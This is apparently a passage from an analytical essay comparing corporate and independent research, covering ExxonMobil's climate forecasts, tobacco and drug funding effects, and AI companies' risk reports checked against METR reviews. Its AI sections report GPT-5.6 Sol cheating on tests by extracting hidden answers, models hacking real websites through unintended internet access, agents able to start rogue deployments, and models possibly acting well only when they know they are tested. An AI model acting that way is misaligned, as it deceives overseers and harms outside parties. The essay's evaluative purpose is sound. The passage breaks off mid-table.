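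In 2020 Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development, published a detailed criticism of the 2017 study in the same journal. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported his two main objections. He said that Supran and Oreskes had examined only a tiny share of the advertorials, and that Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company, had picked them. He also said that they had used Mobil's advertorials from before the merger as evidence that Exxon contradicted itself.

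*Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers the first objection by noting that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so the relevant set was bound to be small. Supran and Oreskes also searched the newspaper's archive for more and published the results in an addendum. Among 1,448 advertisements, they found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused. Of these, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the original sample. When they included every year from 1972 to 2009, the share fell to 51% of 61 advertisements. The objection was partly justified, since the first sample exaggerated the share of doubt. Even so, doubt was over three times as common as acknowledgement between 1989 and 2004, and almost all the acknowledgements from 2005 onwards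 were only implicit, typically in advertisements about saving energy.

The second objection is more serious for decision capture. If scientists at one company make accurate forecasts and a different company runs misleading advertisements, no leader has overridden their own scientists. Supran and Oreskes replied that they had attributed every advertorial to the right company, and that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both. Inherited responsibility may matter in court, but it doesn't show that Mobil's managers knew the advertisements were misleading when they bought them.

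Other evidence does suggest that they knew. A 1983 Mobil status report described estimates that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3 to 6°F (1.7 to 3.3°C), and noted that, if the estimates were right, the sea could flood many coastal cities. In 1995 Mobil helped write an internal primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. The primer rejected the arguments that contrarians were beginning to circulate. Two years later Mobil told newspaper readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". A 1988 Exxon memo set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The problem does not arise after 1999, because Kheshgi, Raymond and the people who placed the advertisements all worked for the same company.

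Each side has also attacked the other's funding. Swarup relied on a review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, and Supran and Oreskes complained that he hadn't disclosed that ExxonMobil paid her for it. But the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for their own 2017 study and, according to the University of Miami's record of the paper, for the 2023 study. The fund has also made grants to Inside Climate News. In The New York Review of Books, the fund described a hope that evidence of what oil companies knew would build support for strong climate policies. The 2023 study is still fairly easy to check, because the memos and the temperature records are public.

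By 2023 the company was no longer arguing that its scientists had been unsure. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that its understanding of climate science had developed along with that of the broader scientific community, which is close to what the study found. But he rejected the inference drawn from this finding. In the fuller statement printed by Common Dreams, he said that critics had recast "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign.

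Part of that defence is sound. An executive could believe the forecasts and still think that cutting fossil fuel use would do more harm than good. The 1982 briefing itself took that view, calling major changes in energy use premature. Overruling a scientist's view of energy policy is different from overruling her finding. But the advertorials and Raymond's interview made claims about the science, which a dispute over policy doesn't explain.

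### Sponsored doubt outside the company

ExxonMobil also funded outsiders who doubted the science, several of whom Supran and Oreskes list in the addendum. In 2005, ExxonMobil joined an oil industry association and a charitable foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch in funding an academic article which argued that carbon dioxide was unlikely to be the main cause of Arctic warming. Two years later, the three also funded an article that was not peer reviewed and found no ground for public alarm about the extinction of polar bears. ExxonMobil also funded the National Black Chamber of Commerce, a business group whose published position was that no sound science supported "the claims of Global Warming".

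Another recipient was the Cato Institute, an American think tank. A report it published in 2004 claimed that those who expected the Earth to cool "had the upper hand" in the 1970s. Supran and colleagues cite a review of scientific papers published from 1965 to 1977, which found that only about 14% anticipated cooling. Black had agreed with the majority in his 1977 briefing.

ExxonMobil conceded in its 2015 statement that its past membership of "broad coalitions that opposed ineffective climate policies" left it open to criticism. It described these disputes as being about policy, but that description doesn't cover articles on the causes of Arctic warming.

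This funding makes the contrast between the two failures less clear than the forecasts alone suggest. The outside authors may have sincerely believed what they wrote, and they may not have had a more accurate draft in their files. If the money shaped their results, their work was an example of findings capture. If they were already sceptics and ExxonMobil chose to support them, it was closer to the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. Supran and Oreskes don't show which happened in any particular case, and a funder's interest doesn't prove an article wrong.

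For the company, though, it was decision capture. ExxonMobil had its own accurate research when it paid for the outside work, so its leaders could have known that the doubt was weak. A government official who read only the sponsored articles would have seen biased or mistaken research and might have concluded that industry money corrupts scientists, even though the company's own scientists were doing good work with industry money at the time.

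### Why the forecasts were good

Exxon's managers needed accurate forecasts to judge how likely governments were to restrict their main product. Its scientists could not have won credibility with officials and academics by publishing results far outside the mainstream. Most of the in-house forecasts also had academic co-authors. Independent groups were studying the same question with similar models, so an Exxon scientist who reported no warming would have had to explain why everyone else had found it.

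Exxon's choice of research questions may have been less balanced. Its 72 peer-reviewed papers dealt almost entirely with methods and with ways to reduce emissions, and only 10 discussed the possible effects of warming. This looks like topic selection, although a small group of modellers might have made the same choice without pressure. The skill scores can't show whether there was pressure, because they measure only the forecasts the scientists made.

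The case disproves the strong version of the first charge, that a company's own scientists cannot produce accurate findings about its products. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do. Supran and colleagues chose Exxon because its research programme was unusually well documented and because it had publicly attacked climate models, so a contrast between its research and its statements was likely. If an oil company's scientists had sincerely forecast no warming, reporters in 2015 would have found no memos contradicting its public statements.

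Journalists and scholars have found that other companies, including Shell, Total, General Motors and Ford, also knew of the danger. But learning about a risk from outside research is easier than producing accurate research on it, and the 2023 study was the first to score any fossil fuel company's forecasts. These companies could also draw on the same independent climate science, so even if they had all made good forecasts, those forecasts would be weak evidence about industries where outsiders cannot do the research themselves.

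## Comparing studies by who paid for them: tobacco, drugs and AI

Researchers measure a funding effect by collecting many studies of the same question, sorting them by who paid, and comparing how often each group reached the conclusion the sponsor wanted. The method has produced striking evidence about tobacco and good evidence about drugs. For AI, scholars have mostly measured who pays for research and which topics it covers, which is easier but doesn't show whether the findings are biased.

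### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Five years later the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. Yet review articles, which summarise existing studies for doctors and officials, kept reaching opposite conclusions. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 of these reviews to find out why. They looked at each review's quality, whether it was peer reviewed, which health effects it covered, when it was published and whether its author had ties to the tobacco industry. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that only the industry ties predicted the conclusion.

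Bero writes that reviews calling passive smoking harmless were about 90 times more likely to have tobacco funding than reviews calling it harmful. That figure is an odds ratio, and it overstates the difference as most people would understand it. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. These invented figures give the same ratio:

| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Odds of "not harmful" |
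|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With industry ties (100 reviews) | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Without industry ties (110 reviews) | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

The odds ratio is 9 divided by 0.1, or 90. But authors with ties were about ten times as likely as the others to call passive smoking harmless (90% against 9%). This second figure is the risk ratio, the share of one group with an outcome divided by the share of the other.

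Even a tenfold difference would be hard to explain by chance or honest disagreement, because every reviewer could read the same published studies. But a reviewer who hoped to find no harm could emphasise the inconclusive ones, since the effect of passive smoking on lung cancer risk is so small that individual studies can easily miss it. A large European study published in 1998 estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk.

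The tobacco industry argued that the independent reviews were the flawed ones, because journals prefer studies with statistically significant results and the published evidence therefore exaggerates the danger. This is a reasonable worry about any medical literature, but it doesn't explain why industry ties were the only measured factor that predicted which reviews found no harm. Bero's funders had an interest too. They were the American Cancer Society and a Californian programme for research on tobacco-related disease. But the reviews she and Barnes classified are published, so a sceptic can classify them again.

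The gap looks much smaller when researchers sort articles by where they appeared. In an earlier study, Bero and colleagues compared articles from symposia on passive smoking with a random sample of journal articles. Of the symposium articles, 46% agreed with the industry that tobacco smoke isn't harmful, compared with 20% of the journal articles, a risk ratio of 2.3. The industry had sponsored only 6 of the 11 symposia, and some journal authors also had industry ties. Both groups therefore mixed sponsored and independent authors, which probably hid part of the funding effect.

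These figures don't show whether the companies' money changed anyone's mind or went to people who already doubted the danger, as in the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe.

### Drugs and medical devices

Medicine has far more data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Lundh and colleagues, brings together 75 papers, each of which had compared a batch of drug or device studies by sponsor. Cochrane is an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its main results, with sponsored studies compared to all others, were:

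| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The extra 14 are roughly one in five of the favourable sponsored results. This is a serious problem for medicine as a whole, but most of the favourable results would have been favourable without sponsorship.

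Some of the difference could arise without bias. If a company sponsors trials only of drugs that already look promising, its trials will succeed more often than other people's. But this can't explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often, because a promising drug should improve both together. If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, they would match in only about 75% of sponsored ones. Lundh and colleagues attribute the more favourable results to sponsorship, although they rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

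The row on harms is the closest to what AI safety researchers study, but it is the least informative. It rests on four papers, and the interval is so wide that sponsored studies could have reported reassuring results less often than independent studies or nearly three times as often.

The funding effect also varies from field to field, so there is no standard figure to apply to AI. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2007 analysis of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times more likely to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

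### How a well-run study can favour its sponsor

To see whether poor methods could explain the sponsored studies' results, Lundh and colleagues compared the studies on standard measures of quality, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and how many patients dropped out. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies, except that sponsored ones more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that patients and doctors didn't know who received which treatment.

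According to the review, as reported by Medical Xpress (2017), a sponsor can also bias a study through how it frames the question, designs and conducts the study, analyses the data, selects results to report and words the conclusions.

Suppose a company tests a new painkiller against an old one. It can give the old drug in a low dose, which makes the new one look better. It can measure pain after two hours, when the new drug works best, and not the next morning. If there are two defensible ways to treat missing data, it can choose the more flattering one. The trial may still be properly randomised and blinded. Standard quality checks will miss the problem because they assess how well the company ran the trial, not whether the comparison was fair. Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, complained that no standard tool counts industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

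Technology research has similar problems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many experiments on social media ask a random group of users to take a short break from a platform. Randomising is good practice, but an experiment like this could find little effect even if the platform did a lot of harm. Polarisation or depression that built up over years may not reverse in a few weeks, and the people taking the break still live among users, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

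A funding effect can also appear when every study is fair. In an invented example, a company and a university each run ten sound trials of similar drugs, and each gets five favourable results. The university publishes all its trials, so 50% of its published trials are favourable. The company publishes all but two of its unfavourable trials, so 62.5% of its published trials are favourable. Withholding those two trials is enough to produce a risk ratio of 1.25, almost exactly what Cochrane found.

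A funding effect is good evidence that sponsorship has skewed the published record, but it can't show how much of the skew comes from biased studies and how much from suppressed ones. Finding that out requires access to the sponsors' internal files.

### What the tobacco companies' files contained

Lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents in the 1990s. The documents show findings capture, decision capture and topic selection, sometimes within the same company.

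*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the tobacco companies' chief executives set up a research committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, who convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and from 1966 the companies' lawyers made many of its funding decisions. The council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects" between 1972 and 1991. Law firms working for the industry also paid for research directly, including studies of how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health. These were real scientific questions, and the researchers may well have answered them correctly, but their work helped draw attention away from cigarettes.

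A second organisation, the Center for Indoor Air Research, had two kinds of grant, which makes the selection of topics unusually easy to see. Scientists reviewed applications for one kind, and 70% of the resulting projects examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed applications for the other. Almost two-thirds of their projects concerned second-hand smoke, but most measured people's exposure to it rather than its effects on their health. Bero suggests that the industry wanted data to support its claim that people breathe in too little second-hand smoke to suffer serious harm.

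Some of the sponsored research was dishonest. One study funded by the Center concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in it. Tobacco companies also paid for a Japanese study meant to discredit Hirayama's. A law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. One of the Japanese investigators, who hadn't known about the publication, still had the original data. He reported that the consultant had left out data that didn't support the industry's argument, and that including them changed the conclusion.

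Philip Morris also had inconvenient evidence of its own, from a German laboratory it bought in 1970. The laboratory's coordinator reported to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. They kept back studies suggesting that the smoke drifting from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but published one suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea. Outside authors with industry ties were assuring the public that second-hand smoke was harmless. Critics would have been right to say both that the industry's scientists were biased and that its executives hid good science, as with ExxonMobil and the outside sceptics it funded.

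Capture of corporate decisions can also lead to capture of research findings. In 1986 a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, an American tobacco company, advised that its affiliate British American Tobacco should stop producing information abroad "that is helpful to plaintiffs". A company that follows such advice does not need to suppress accurate findings later, because its scientists never produce them.

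The tobacco industry also funded a review of research on sudden infant death. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, the review's conclusions about second-hand smoke changed. The article argues that the industry pays for research to make sure that favourable messages reach the public, in reply to defenders of such funding who say that academics keep final approval of what they publish. If company staff saw the original conclusions before the change, the review is a case of decision capture, even though an outsider wrote it.

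### Which topics AI companies publish on

The best evidence on topic selection in AI comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It compares research on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability out of 9,439. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas of risk. They divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions, so a company with two of the four authors got half a paper. This left 1,527 corporate papers and 3,578 academic ones.

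Safety was the subject of 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. The companies concentrated on testing and alignment (training models to behave as intended). Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues accuse the companies of severely neglecting risks that arise once a product is in use. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with any of the eight areas, but only 6% of university papers did, and the gap varies by area. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

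| Area of risk | Academic papers per 1,000 | Corporate papers per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Influence on behaviour, such as persuasion and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
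| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Universities may publish more on medicine and finance because they employ more doctors and economists. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for the gap on misinformation, since a company has little to gain from documenting how its product spreads falsehoods. The companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers notice errors and stop paying.

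Universities, like companies, hardly studied persuasion and addiction, the topics one would most expect a company to avoid. Strauss and colleagues counted 16 academic papers and 6 corporate ones on behavioural risks, but none in either group on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Character.ai, a chatbot company, already faced lawsuits over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. If corporate self-interest were the only reason for the gap, we would expect universities to have filled it.

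One reason they didn't may be that the companies hold the records of what users say to chatbots. Another is that the universities aren't a clean comparison group. Abdalla and Abdalla found that most of the AI ethics professors whose funding they could trace had some financial tie to a large technology company. As with the symposium articles on smoking, industry money in both groups would make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

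Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. A researcher who sincerely believes that future AI systems could kill millions of people will choose to work on alignment over chatbot addiction no matter who employs her. Her priorities may be wrong, but her choice isn't evidence that her employer's interests influenced her.

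The count also covers only published research and leaves out system cards. A company could have studied how persuasive its chatbot is and reported the result in a system card, in which case there was no gap, or kept it secret, which would be suppression. The keyword search looked for "addictive" and "persuasion", so it would also miss a paper on loneliness that used neither word.

Where the companies have blind spots, other researchers may well inherit them. Corporate papers on generative AI had an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for academic papers. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. But nothing in the study implies that the companies' papers were wrong.

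### Counting industry ties

Bosten and Kleinberg found that the share of language-processing papers with an industry author stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. Of the 16,226 papers with an industry author, 1,574 had only industry authors, so about nine in ten were collaborations with people outside industry. That makes it hard to divide the field into company research and independent research. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

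In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company names to identify industry funding. Industry-funded papers made up 0.6% of the total in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Over the last five years of the study, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

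They also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, because it cites other industry-funded work about 2% more than average. But by the same measure, papers with other funding and papers with none showed an even stronger preference for citing their own group. Industry-funded papers also cited only a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none.

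The two studies found industry ties on 36% of 2022 papers in one and 9% in the other. They cover different conferences, but the definition of a tie probably matters more. Google employees have little reason to thank Google for a grant, so a paper written entirely by them could easily count as unfunded if ties are identified from acknowledgements. Using acknowledgements to compare the conclusions of AI safety papers would risk classing many of the companies' own researchers as independent.

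### Comparing what AI papers conclude

These two studies and the one by Strauss and colleagues don't compare the conclusions of AI safety papers by funder, so their evidence about ties, topics and citations can't show whether AI safety research has a funding effect like the one in tobacco or drug research.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest two ways to look for a funding effect in language processing research. Others could use their data to check whether papers with industry authors present their findings differently. They also propose comparing researchers' work before and after joining a company, which could help separate influence from selection. If a researcher was just as optimistic before she was hired, the company may have chosen her for her views. If she became more optimistic afterwards, the company's influence is a more likely cause, although she may also have changed her mind because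 of something she learned there.

Anyone making the comparison would first have to decide what counts as a favourable conclusion. A drug company wants its drug to work, and an AI company presumably wants its safeguards to work, but it is less clear whether an AI company benefits from a finding that its model is dangerous. The finding could delay a launch, or it could serve as advertising for how powerful the model is. The fairest test would use a question where the company's interest is plain, such as whether its safeguards prevent misuse of its model, and the people classifying the papers would not see the authors' names.

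Such a comparison would also need roughly 200 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in drug research (64% favourable against 50%) at the usual 5% significance threshold. Strauss and colleagues found only 383 corporate papers on safety and reliability, spread over many different questions. A few dozen papers would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the passive-smoking reviews, so a comparison on a single well-studied question could at least rule out bias on that scale. Comparing a company's tests with outside tests of the same model doesn't require hundreds of papers, although each comparison covers only one product.

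## AI companies' risk assessments compared with outside tests

The most direct test for findings capture at an AI company is to have an outside group assess the same model. METR, a non-profit research group, has done this several times since 2025, mostly by reviewing Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. METR has agreed with the companies' main conclusions about risk but has repeatedly found their evidence weaker than they claimed.

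### Where judgement enters

A developer assessing its own model has to decide which tests to run, how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, how to score strange behaviour, and whether the results cross a threshold in its safety framework. Honest people can disagree about each of these choices.

Estimates of a model's abilities can depend on how much effort goes into the set-up. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggested that the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with a much more expensive set-up, such as one that takes the most common answer from 1,000 attempts. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 dangerous, since sabotage would require far greater abilities. But for a model closer to a threshold,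 the same difference in effort could change the conclusion.

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give attackers significant help, but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic published the unwelcome finding, so this doesn't look like findings capture, but it's an open question whether the company had a good reason to change the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worried that it ignored other ways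 AI could help attackers.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. For example, Sol sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer.

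The scoring of these attempts matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length:

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 hours | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 128 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 60% at 8 hours to 20% at 32 hours, so the time horizon is between 8 and 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never drops below 70%, and the horizon is longer than the longest task. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate reaches 50% at 32 hours, but that figure is based on only four attempts, and there is no evidence about the longest tasks.

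METR got a similar pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three figures is clearly right. The first may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The last is probably too high, because it gives the model credit for work it didn't do. A developer scoring its own model could choose the low figure to argue that the model was safe, or the high one to advertise it. METR had a standard method, which makes it harder to pick a figure to suit a purpose, but METR didn't consider any of the three robust.

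METR still had to judge whether Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test results that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet the threshold.

### Sabotage and rogue agents

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act against their developers' wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. METR agreed after reading an unredacted version and questioning Anthropic's staff. It also agreed that each of the report's nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, added little risk.

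METR's final review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. Several concerned overconfidence. For instance, METR thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out the possibility that Opus 4 behaved well in tests because it could tell it was being tested. None of the twelve problems was that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

The twelve criticisms all point in the same direction, but they may be weaker evidence of bias than the one-sided errors in the public works forecasts. A reviewer checking an argument that a model is safe will naturally look for gaps in the reassurance, and would find some in an unbiased report too. The report was also a pilot. Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold that would require such a report, so the company had less to lose from an alarming conclusion than it would before a launch.

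One error is more telling because Anthropic corrected it only after METR asked for details. AI models often write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers check this text for signs of bad intentions. The text is less trustworthy if training rewards the model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4's reasoning. After looking more closely, it found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR doesn't suggest that anyone at Anthropic knew the first answer was wrong, which is consistent with both findings capture and an ordinary mistake.

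In March 2026, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it called several supporting claims weak. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

Five months later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records, which suggests that it had been too confident in its ability to spot misbehaviour. But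 the new rating covers more capable models than those METR had reviewed, so it doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were wrong. Anthropic also raised the rating itself, which a company determined to reassure people would not have done.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It expected that to become easier within months.

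This sounds more alarming than Anthropic's "very low", but both judgements may be right because they concern different things, and a small rogue deployment that staff can shut down isn't a catastrophe. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and gave an overall judgement for the industry. This makes the report useful for judging the danger, but much less useful for telling whether one company's assessments are more biased than another's.

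### Can AI do Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's claims about automated research are the clearest example of weak evidence that favoured the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research as very low. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

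METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who each thought it was 1%, but only the second group would support a rating of "very low". Staff could also read in the survey's title and opening lines that it would help to rule a danger threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

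Five of the 16 did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may well be true, but checking only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if every conversation is honest. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answers are too alarming while three are too reassuring. Following up only the alarming answers corrects three mistakes and leaves the other three. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

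Anthropic then wrote that none of the five participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no" and expected the company to correct the report. The flaws in the survey's design look like findings capture. The miscount is closer to reframing, since Anthropic had the right information in its files. But the error was small, and METR knew about it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

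METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it doing so. Anthropic's rating was probably right, but the survey it used couldn't support that rating and might have produced the same reassuring answer about a dangerous model.

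METR also argued that Anthropic was asking too narrow a question, since AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic's later assessments address speed. A blog post about the August report, *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached this threshold. The Next Web reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its products, and that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster as a result.

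These claims can both be true. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the overall gain is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not affected + share affected ÷ how much faster AI makes it)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster. Research as a whole then becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast, which is below the threshold. If coding takes up 60% of their time instead, research becomes about 2.2 times as fast, which is above it. A small change in an assumption could therefore decide whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Outsiders can't easily check such an assumption because the company holds the records of how its staff spend their time.

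Different measures can also give different impressions of the same model. Mowshowitz compared two of Anthropic's results for Model 2, which the company uses only internally. On an index of overall capability, the model was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, while the earlier Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He guessed that the index understated the model's abilities.

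Outside support for Anthropic's judgement on speed is limited. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again rated the risk from automated AI research as low and said METR's testing was consistent with this. But testing a model can only show what it can do, and working out whether a company's research has doubled in speed also requires knowing how fast it would have gone without AI.

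### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the previous October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. No outside evaluator has published a test of the claim, so nobody can say whether OpenAI judged its own system too generously.

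Any bias probably made OpenAI's AI look more capable, because the company had publicly promised an AI intern by September. By contrast, a company assessing a model against a safety threshold has a reason to make it look limited. It would be useful to check whether a company uses the same measurements to demonstrate capability and to assess safety.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its staff use AI. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) noted that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI found that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but acknowledged that they also had much more computing power.

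The agents' success rate is more relevant evidence. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether the agents succeeded, excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain, and reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, and the agents presumably need more help with those.

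OpenAI disclosed most of these weaknesses itself, which is some evidence against findings capture. It wrote that the pace of research probably wasn't rising as fast as AI use, and that people still decided which ideas to pursue. Its claim is compatible with METR's view that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, since an intern who needs direction is far from replacing a research team. But OpenAI's definition was loose enough that it could probably have announced success somewhat earlier or later.

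### When an outside evaluator agrees

An evaluator's agreement is weak evidence if it depends on what the company supplies. For example, if a company's test was too easy, an evaluator who reads only the results will probably also be reassured.

The likelihood ratio can show how much this matters. In an invented example, one evaluator works mainly from the company's documents and another runs her own tests.

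| | Agrees if the assessment is sound | Agrees if it is biased | Likelihood ratio |
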